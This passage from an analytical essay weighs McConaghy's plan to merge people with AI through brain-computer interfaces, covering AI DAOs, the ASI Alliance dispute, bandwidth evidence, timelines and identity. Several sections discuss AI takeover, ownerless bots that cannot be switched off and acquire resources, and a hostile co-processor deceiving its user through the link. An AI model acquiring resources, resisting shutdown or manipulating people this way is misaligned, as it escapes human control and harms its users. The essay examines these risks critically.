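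A smart contract controls only the money that reaches it, so PoetAI could open a second account and sell its best poems there. A court could punish a person for doing that, but Hayes's argument starts from the premise that nobody can punish an AI. He insists that all of the DAO's business take place on a public blockchain, yet the contract cannot make PoetAI comply. PoetAI might behave well so that it can borrow again, as human borrowers often do, but that is a weaker guarantee than the certainty Hayes promises investors. The collateral is also poor, since tokens in a failing AI would not be worth much.

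Hayes also predicts that the price of ether should rise sharply and that buying tokens in the right exchanges would bring large profits. McConaghy foresees much the same kind of AI but also sees it as a threat to people.

### Goertzel and the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded SingularityNET, wants a network of many independent operators to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of things people can. He sees a major danger in a few companies or governments owning it. His project tries to build decentralization into the AI itself. Forkast quotes him as saying that SingularityNET's programming language, MeTTa, is both the AI's "language of thought" and the language for smart contracts on a new blockchain. Developers were still testing that blockchain.

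Decentralization would make it harder for one company to monopolize AI or set its goals in secret, but it would offer less protection against the AI itself. A system thousands of people trained together could still pursue aims none of them chose, and it would be harder to switch off than one in a single company's data centre.

McConaghy, who has also advised SingularityNET, joined forces with Goertzel anyway. On 27 March 2024, Ocean Protocol, SingularityNET and Fetch.ai announced an alliance and a plan to merge their tokens, which were together worth $7.5 billion. In the founding statement, *Fetch.ai, Singularitynet and Ocean Protocol Unite to Create the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance* (2024), they argued that the benefits of superintelligence were too great for a few to control and that competing with the big technology companies would take immense resources. Fetch.ai would contribute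 its AI agents, SingularityNET its research and Ocean its data-sharing tools. Bruce Pon, Ocean's chief executive, called the shared token "the glue" that would give everyone common incentives, according to ITWeb Africa's *Fetch.ai, Ocean Protocol and SingularityNET Unite to Create Artificial Superintelligence Alliance*. Goertzel became the alliance's chief executive, and Pon and McConaghy were to sit on its council.

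McConaghy had published *bci/acc*, which warned about superintelligence, only nine weeks earlier. The two positions are compatible if he thinks superintelligence is coming anyway and doesn't want a few companies to own it. But the alliance's stated aim was to create superintelligence, and success would have left less time to develop brain interfaces.

The board of the Superintelligence Alliance confirms that Ocean resigned on 9 October 2025. The Block's *Ocean Protocol withdraws from AI token alliance with Fetch.ai and SingularityNET* reports that Ocean said it wanted its own funding, more flexibility for token holders, and a way to reduce the token supply. Two weeks later, in a message on Ocean Protocol's channel, Pon appealed to principles of decentralization such as "non-coercion" and individual ownership. According to Forkast, Ocean has also blamed pressure from Fetch.ai. These reasons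 concern money and independence, not the danger of superintelligence.

The alliance's board replied that Ocean appeared to have broken its contracts. In November, Fetch.ai and three token holders filed a class action against Ocean's organizations and founders, including McConaghy. According to CryptoSlate's *Crypto’s flagship AI project fractures*, the plaintiffs allege that Ocean promised hundreds of millions of tokens as community rewards, converted 661 million of them into 286 million of Fetch.ai's tokens, and sold about 263 million of those. Ocean disputes the allegations, saying that the tokens belong to a separate Cayman Islands trust and that the trust never signed the merger agreement (Okoth, 2025, *Ocean Protocol Denies Token Theft Allegations as ASI Alliance Rift Deepens*).

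The suit also bears on Hayes's argument, because even if a state cannot punish software, it can often find the people who control it. The plaintiffs say that Ocean described its DAO as fully autonomous while a small group could move its assets. In February 2026 the founders argued that a New York court had no jurisdiction over them or the decentralized organization, according to Law360's *Fetch Compute, Inc. et al v. Pon et al*. CryptoSlate notes that American courts have treated DAOs as ordinary associations when they could identify the people in control.

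### Enhancing a few people or everybody

Neuralink has the best-known programme for connecting brains to computers. Its stated mission is to restore autonomy to patients now and "unlock human potential tomorrow". Musk has given AI as a reason for the longer-term goal, and when he presented the company's technology in 2019, he spoke of achieving a kind of symbiosis with AI. McConaghy also wants this symbiosis, but he would win over healthy customers before asking anyone to have surgery. He was pleased that Neuralink had named its first product Telepathy, because the name fitted his own idea of silent messaging.

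The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports emerging technologies, covers a wider range of methods. Its 2025 neurotechnology workshop gathered 60 scientists, builders and funders to discuss BCIs and whole brain emulation, or uploading. The organizers hoped this work would help people collaborate or compete with AI, or teach engineers to build AI more like a human mind. Project proposals from the workshop were eligible for the institute's grants. The programme included talks on Neuralink's next five years and on interfaces that need no implant, so it covered both routes that McConaghy compares.

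Some writers on LessWrong, an online forum long interested in AI risk, share the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that no alignment method available today will work on a superintelligent system. They would therefore use BCIs or other means to make a few researchers much smarter. One proposal aims for minds three to six standard deviations beyond the ablest people alive. If the best researchers are four standard deviations above average, or about one person in 30,000, then three more would make them one in roughly 800 billion on a normal bell curve. That is several times the number of people who have ever lived. The curve is not reliable that far out, but the proposal clearly calls for minds far smarter than any known person's.

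The reasoning is that a few people produce most of the important research, so raising the highest level of human ability could matter more than raising the average. Enhanced researchers might learn how to build an AI that reliably accepts correction, or persuade governments to agree to a pause.

McConaghy wants "at least a good chunk of humanity" to be able to compete with AI, which is much more demanding than enhancing a few hundred volunteer researchers. The volunteers could accept surgery and expense that ordinary customers would refuse, and nobody would have to invent a popular product first. They also would not have to keep pace with AI forever. If they solved alignment, everyone else would benefit without an implant.

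But somebody would have to make the researchers smarter and then give them time to work, which is one reason Yudkowsky also wants a halt to AI development. Everyone else would also have to trust the researchers. McConaghy's comparison with ants applies to enhanced people too, especially if they are unusually good at persuading others. A mass market would spread the power more widely. Starting with the researchers would still be sensible, because their success would make the rest of McConaghy's race unnecessary, and what engineers learned from them would help build devices for everyone else.

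The approaches compare as follows.

| Approach | What it would speed up | What it relies on to prevent an AI takeover | Part for blockchains |
|---|---|---|---|
| e/acc | Technology in general, including AI | Many AIs that keep one another in check | None needed |
| d/acc | Defensive and decentralized technologies | Better defences, a brake on chips and, later, merging with AI | Verification, including of the signatures for the brake |
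| Hayes | AI businesses organized as DAOs | No safeguard; he is writing for investors | Enforcing an AI's contracts |
| Goertzel and the alliance | Decentralized AGI and superintelligence | Wide ownership and control | Running and coordinating the AI |
| Neuralink | Medical implants, then implants for healthy people | Symbiosis between people and AI | None |
| LessWrong writers | The intelligence of a few researchers | A solution to alignment | None |
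| bci/acc | Brain interfaces for the mass market | People who can keep pace with AI | Protecting thoughts and, later, whole minds |

### Building what he warns about

McConaghy says people could not unplug a superintelligent AI, and he also works on agents that nobody can switch off, such as the ownerless forecasting bots planned for Predictoor.

He has three reasons. He told Rutt that decentralized training could produce AI models "fully owned by everyone participating", which he considers healthier than leaving AI to a few large companies. He expects AIs to acquire resources anyway, whether people hand them over or the AIs take them. He also wants human minds on silicon to have the same protection against being unplugged, so he thinks people will need the technology too.

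The second reason is the weakest, because his own plan relies on people starting out with far more resources than new AIs. Bots that keep their earnings reduce that advantage, and a more capable AI could use the same tools to keep what it earns. The effect is small while the bots only forecast prices, but the project is meant to grow.

The other reasons don't require bots without owners either. Many people can own a model together and keep the right to shut it down. A person whose mind runs on silicon would need secure keys and computers that no single company controls, and Ocean could develop both while every bot still had an owner. Of McConaghy's main proposals, only the self-owning cars, forests and other systems of Nature 2.0 need the final step. He could drop that step without weakening his case for brain interfaces much.

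### A project with a token

McConaghy's BCI work is part of Ocean Protocol and combines brain technology with AI, data engineering and blockchain protocols. He combines them to protect privacy, since Ocean already has tools that let people control access to their data.

Ocean also has a tradable token, OCEAN. In Ocean Protocol's *The Ocean Token*, the foundation states that it gave up control of the token's contract in mid-2023 and that teams building on Ocean may choose whether to use the token in their products. A brain interface from Ocean would therefore not have to involve OCEAN. But when Ocean left the alliance, it promised to spend part of the profits from spin-out companies on buying and destroying OCEAN, which would make each remaining token a larger share of the total. If the BCI work became a profitable spin-out, OCEAN holders could gain from it, and a founder's enthusiasm could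 help the price long before the work made any profit.

McConaghy's commercial interest is a reason for more caution about some of his claims than others. He proposed brain interfaces as an answer to AI in 2016, a year before Ocean existed, and the proposal doesn't need a token. His commercial interest bears more directly on the claim, made in the announcement of his 2025 conference talk, that brain interfaces must use blockchains. Encryption on a device the user controls would protect many recordings without a blockchain, and Neuralink and the LessWrong writers argue for enhancement without relying on blockchains.

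## Would it work? Bandwidth, speed and control

McConaghy's plan assumes that the slow link between brains and computers is people's main handicap. He said on The Jim Rutt Show that he thinks much faster than he can communicate. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued against this assumption in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Is the link the bottleneck?

Bostrom notes that the retina sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, which the visual cortex specializes in interpreting. He argues that more data would not make anybody think or learn much faster unless the parts of the brain that interpret data, which are most of the brain, improved too. A device that removed this bottleneck would have to do nearly everything a brain does, so it would be an artificial general intelligence and could run outside the body, without surgery. Bostrom adds that implants risk infection, bleeding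 and cognitive decline, while healthy people can get most of the benefits through their eyes and hands.

McConaghy can accept much of this. He wants a co-processor as capable as a general AI, attached to a brain so that it stays part of a person. But if the co-processor has to be a general AI, somebody must invent general AI before anyone can merge with it, and other people will run the same software with no person attached. *Be the AGI you want to see in the world*, a LessWrong proposal, describes a possible way around this, which is to connect electrodes to an artificial neural network and train the network to predict and write the brain's own activity. Its builders might then not need to know how to make a general AI. They would need far more detailed recordings than today's implants provide, and the idea is presented as highly speculative.

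Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A skilled typist, for example, produces ten characters a second, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable. Memorizing can be about as slow as typing, so slow fingers don't explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> possible arrangements, and one record holder memorized the arrangement in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Other activities in the survey range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, so 10 is a rough average, not a fixed limit.

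Zheng and Meister call the feeling of thinking much faster than one can speak "the Musk illusion". A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, which feels like being able to do them all, but people do them one at a time. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk use a telephone instead of an implant, because they predict he would communicate through the implant at about 10 bits per second.

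But their measurements all come from people using ordinary bodies. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, Jiang (2026) allows that a faster internal stream of plans or meanings may exist and treats its size as an open question, but still expects diminishing returns. An implant might detect a word the user is only considering, a movement the user then cancels, or an emotion the user hasn't noticed. None of these is a message until the user selects and confirms it, which takes time.

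*The Case for High-Data-Rate BCIs*, from Paradromics, objects that the conclusion assumes the 10 bits per second capture everything. Paradromics makes high-data-rate implants, so it has a commercial reason to dispute the estimate. But in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, its founder, Matt Angle, describes the same evidence as showing a bottleneck of less than 50 bits per second. Even going from 10 to 50 bits per second would be a fivefold gain, far below the 100- to 1,000-fold gain that McConaghy foresees.

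The blogger mdserruya, in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, points out that bonobos have much the same eyes, ears and hands as people, and that "a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink remains a bonobo." McConaghy could reply that he proposes linking the brain to a powerful computer. But then the computer would supply the extra ability, as Bostrom argued.

McConaghy also wants bandwidth so that the brain can correct the co-processor, but the amount of data may matter less for this than he thinks. OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's rankings of answers to about 33,000 prompts. It asked them to rank at most nine answers per prompt. Even if every ranking had included nine answers, the rankings would have held about 600,000 bits, which one person could send in 17 hours at 10 bits per second. The workers needed far longer because they had to read the answers and decide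 which were better, and a faster link would not have helped them decide.

An implant could collect feedback faster by reading reactions, such as the signal a brain produces when something looks wrong, before the person has thought about them. This is probably the strongest argument for high bandwidth. But the co-processor could also learn from reactions the person would reject on reflection, such as a flash of envy. Wrongly decoded approval would also have a more lasting effect than a wrongly decoded message in one conversation, because it changes how the co-processor behaves from then on.

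### What interfaces can do so far

The longest home trial of a speech implant involved one man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. Electrodes in his brain record his attempts to speak, and software turns them into text. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* reports that he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over nearly two years, with no researchers present, and kept a full-time job. He communicated almost two million words at an average of 56 a minute. When researchers asked him to say words shown on a screen, the software got more than 99% of them right.

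Earlier speech implants were no slower. The review *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* reports that one decoded 62 words a minute and another 78, in one participant each, but both got about a quarter of the words wrong. Recent implants have improved on accuracy and reliability, which matter enormously to a patient, but not on speed, perhaps because the user still has to attempt each word.

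Devices outside the skull are much slower. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested a headband that picks up muscle and eye signals as well as brain signals. People pointing at targets with it reached less than a tenth of the mouse's rate. The table compares these results with ordinary activities, counting text at one bit per character, as Zheng and Meister do. The pointing tests calculate bits differently, so only large differences between rates are meaningful.

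| Activity | Direction | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing with the Brainfingers headband | Out of the brain | 0.3–0.5 |
| Pointing with a mouse | Out of the brain | 4.8–6.4 |
| Speaking through an implant at 56 words a minute | Out of the brain | 4.7 |
| Skilled typing | Out of the brain | 10 |
| Reading English | Into the brain | 28–45 |

Larger machines can extract more information from the brain without surgery. In 2025 researchers at Meta recorded the brain activity of 35 healthy volunteers while they typed sentences, using a magnetic scanner for some and EEG for others. Software then reconstructed the sentences, getting about a third of the characters wrong from the magnetic recordings and about two thirds from EEG. The magnetic scanner needs a shielded room, and the volunteers were pressing real keys rather than only imagining typing.

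McConaghy has more hope for near-infrared light, which can detect activity in the visual cortex from outside the head. Rutt imagined people exchanging mental images every 25 milliseconds and thought this would need deep implants. McConaghy answered, "Not necessarily". But the infrared method detects changes in blood flow, which take several seconds to rise and fall after the neurons fire. It might recover a picture that somebody holds in mind, but it is too slow to exchange images at the rate Rutt imagined.

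All these devices only read from the brain. Writing to it is less advanced, but improving. Zheng and Meister noted that after decades of work on electrical implants in the eye, every patient was still legally blind. A trial of a newer retinal chip, PRIMA, had better results in 2025. Of the 32 people with macular degeneration tested after a year, 26 could see meaningfully more sharply. However, PRIMA repairs a channel that healthy people already have.

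Writing a skill would be harder still. Jiang explains that a pianist's ability depends on their own hands, muscles and years of correcting mistakes, so another person's brain could not simply receive a copy of the pianist's brain activity. Jiang leaves open whether an implant could write purely factual knowledge. Stimulation might speed up practice, which would be useful but much less than McConaghy needs.

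An experiment could settle much of the argument over bandwidth. Healthy volunteers would work on difficult problems with the same AI assistant, once through a keyboard and screen and once through an implant. McConaghy would be right about the link if the implant gave them a large advantage that kept growing with more electrodes, and Bostrom would be right if the advantage levelled off at a few times the speed of typing. Nobody can run the experiment yet because surgeons put these implants only in patients.

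### Can interfaces arrive in time?

In early 2024 McConaghy expected superintelligence in three to ten years, or between early 2027 and early 2034. Rutt suspected it would take longer than ten. Evidence since then has favoured McConaghy's estimate, but it has also made his plan harder to carry out.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 the best public models had reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year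 of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on each task. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but at this pace an error that large moves the 2028 date by only about four months. There is more uncertainty about what the horizon measures, because a model that completes a programming task that would take a person a year half the time is not necessarily a thousand times smarter than people at everything. The trend makes McConaghy's dates plausible, but it doesn't show that superintelligence will arrive on those dates.

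Implants are moving at the pace of medical trials. Neuralink put its first device in a patient in January 2024 and had a little over 30 participants by November 2026. That month, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let it begin a pivotal trial, the kind a company uses to seek permission to sell a device. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that Neuralink called it the first such trial of an implantable BCI in the United States. The company did not say how many people would take part or how long the trial would last, but people with ALS may be eligible. Success would not guarantee approval. Paradromics, which is at an earlier stage, began human trials in 2026, and in October the FDA let it recruit people who live more than four hours' drive from its study sites.

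The number of participants grew from one to 30 in 34 months, doubling about every seven months. If that rate continued, implants would reach 1% of humanity, about 80 million people, in early 2039, five years after McConaghy's window ends. Hardly any medical device has spread so fast for so long, and surgeons would have to operate on tens of millions of healthy people.

McConaghy knows that brain-computer interfaces are behind in the race with AI, so he would start with devices that need no surgery. Those could reach millions of people quickly, since factories can make headsets as fast as customers buy them. But the headsets that could spread before superintelligence arrives have the weakest connection to the brain, and the implants with a better connection have a few dozen users. Rutt made much the same objection when he said he did not think eye tracking or near-infrared light could "tame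 the ASI beast".

The plan looks better if AI stalls, if governments slow it down, or if AI itself speeds up neurotechnology. The last is quite possible, because much of the work is decoding signals and designing electronics, and AI is already good at software. Surgery and long-term safety data would still take time. If no regulator has allowed high-bandwidth implants in healthy people by 2030, mass adoption by 2034 is very unlikely.

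### Could a hostile AI use the link?

Even if the devices arrived in time, they might not keep their users safe. Rutt said in the interview that many successful hackers work by manipulating people, and wondered whether superintelligent AIs would use BCIs to hack humans. An AI that can stimulate a person's neurons directly might make them do anything, without having to persuade them as an AI that can only talk would.

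McConaghy replied that the brain would have a much faster connection to its own co-processor than the co-processor had to the outside world, and that constant feedback would keep the co-processor aligned with the person. If it really were part of the person, he said, being hacked by it would make no sense. But he conceded that the silicon might only pretend to be the person, convince the brain, and use that trust to get in, which he called "certainly a risk." Rutt said he would do exactly that if he were a malevolent AI.

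The difference in connection speeds offers little protection, because a hostile program can be small and an ordinary internet connection can deliver a megabyte of code in a fraction of a second. People also couldn't easily cut the co-processor off from the internet, because much of its value would come from dealing with the world. Rutt expects such agents to make lunch reservations and rearrange doctors' appointments with one another, and he worries that something harmful could emerge from these interactions.

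A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *We have to Upgrade* questions whether the link is worth having. They argue that nobody should give an AI they distrust access to their brain, and that an AI that wants to help will understand people well enough through speech. This is a good argument against connecting to a finished superintelligence, but it is less convincing against McConaghy's growth path, in which the user learns whether to trust the co-processor while it is still weak.

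McConaghy could reduce the danger by making the link one-way. Correcting the co-processor only requires reading from the brain, and the co-processor could answer through glasses or a loudspeaker. It would then have no direct way to stimulate neurons. A hostile AI could still watch the user's reactions and adjust its arguments until they worked. The user would also lose some of the closeness that McConaghy hopes will make the silicon feel like part of the self. Security researchers could test both designs by attacking them in animals or simulations long before healthy people bought either.

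### Would AIs without human partners pull ahead?

Rutt's other objection was that a co-processor that has to stay in step with a brain might fall far behind an AI that doesn't. He compared this to taming the skateboard and doing nothing about the Lamborghini. McConaghy agreed that this was the risk, relied on people's head start in money and computers, and called the outcome "a big open question".

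Rutt then offered him a hopeful precedent from chess. For about 18 years after the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Rutt said, teams of people and computers could reliably beat computers alone. He added that the equivalent period with AI might last only 1.8 years.

The record supports part of this. In 2005 an online tournament admitted people, programs and mixed teams, and two American amateurs with three ordinary computers finished ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs more than their chess. The 18 years are hard to confirm, because such open tournaments only started in 2005. The advantage has certainly shrunk. Correspondence chess allows players to consult programs, and its top players now draw nearly every game, which suggests that human judgment rarely adds enough to win. The amateurs' victory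 is evidence for good teamwork, but they used keyboards and screens, so it isn't evidence for implants.

Experiments outside chess gave similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. On average, the teams did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone. When people were better than the AI, adding the AI improved their results by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered its results by 0.54. Teams did worse than the better partner on decisions, but may have done better on tasks such as writing.

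Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and stronger AI has not removed the problem. In a later trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases, and access to GPT-4 made little difference to their scores. Doctors with access scored 76%, and those with ordinary reference material scored 74%. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with ordinary material.

The teams did badly mainly because people couldn't tell when to trust the AI and when to overrule it. McConaghy could say that none of these people had a brain interface, but a faster connection does not give people that judgment. A person who reliably deferred to a better AI would avoid the loss, but would contribute little to the work.

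People may still have a useful role despite these results. They often know things about a situation that nobody has told the machine, as the engineers did at McConaghy's first company. They also hold authority. McConaghy observes that a human enters the password that releases $50 million to manufacture a chip. That authority could outlast any advantage in skill because it depends on laws and institutions, but it doesn't require an implant. To show that merging helps people compete, researchers would have to find that people with BCIs beat the same AI working alone, and still beat it after the AI improved.

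### Would it still be the same person?

McConaghy's path ends with the old brain dying and the silicon carrying on, which he says "will still be you." Philosophers disagree about whether it could be. A tradition going back to John Locke ties a person's identity to memory and other psychological connections, and on that view a mind could in principle move to a new substrate. Others hold that a person is a living animal and so dies with the body, no matter how good the copy is.

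Copying is a problem for the psychological view. If a silicon mind with the right memories is the person, then two identical ones have an equal claim, yet one person cannot be two. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit concluded that people should care about whether their memories, intentions and character continue, rather than about identity. McConaghy's hope that some future minds can trace their origins to human ones fits Parfit's conclusion fairly well.

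Parfit's answer still requires the memories and character to be in the silicon, and McConaghy's growth path does not ensure that they are. In the usual thought experiment about gradual uploading, surgeons replace neurons one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job, but McConaghy's co-processor grows beside the brain and does additional work. It may eventually have a thousand times the brain's computing power while the brain still holds the childhood memories. Disconnecting the brain would then lose those memories, so it would not be like cutting a fingernail. A network trained to predict the brain's activity, as in the LessWrong proposal, would come closer to replacing the brain.

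The user could check part of this before making an irreversible choice. Doctors could anaesthetise the brain for an hour while friends talked to the silicon side and tested what it remembered and cared about. If the silicon side failed, the user would have a clear reason not to disconnect the brain. Passing would show that the memories and character had carried over, but not that the person would wake up as the silicon if the brain never woke.
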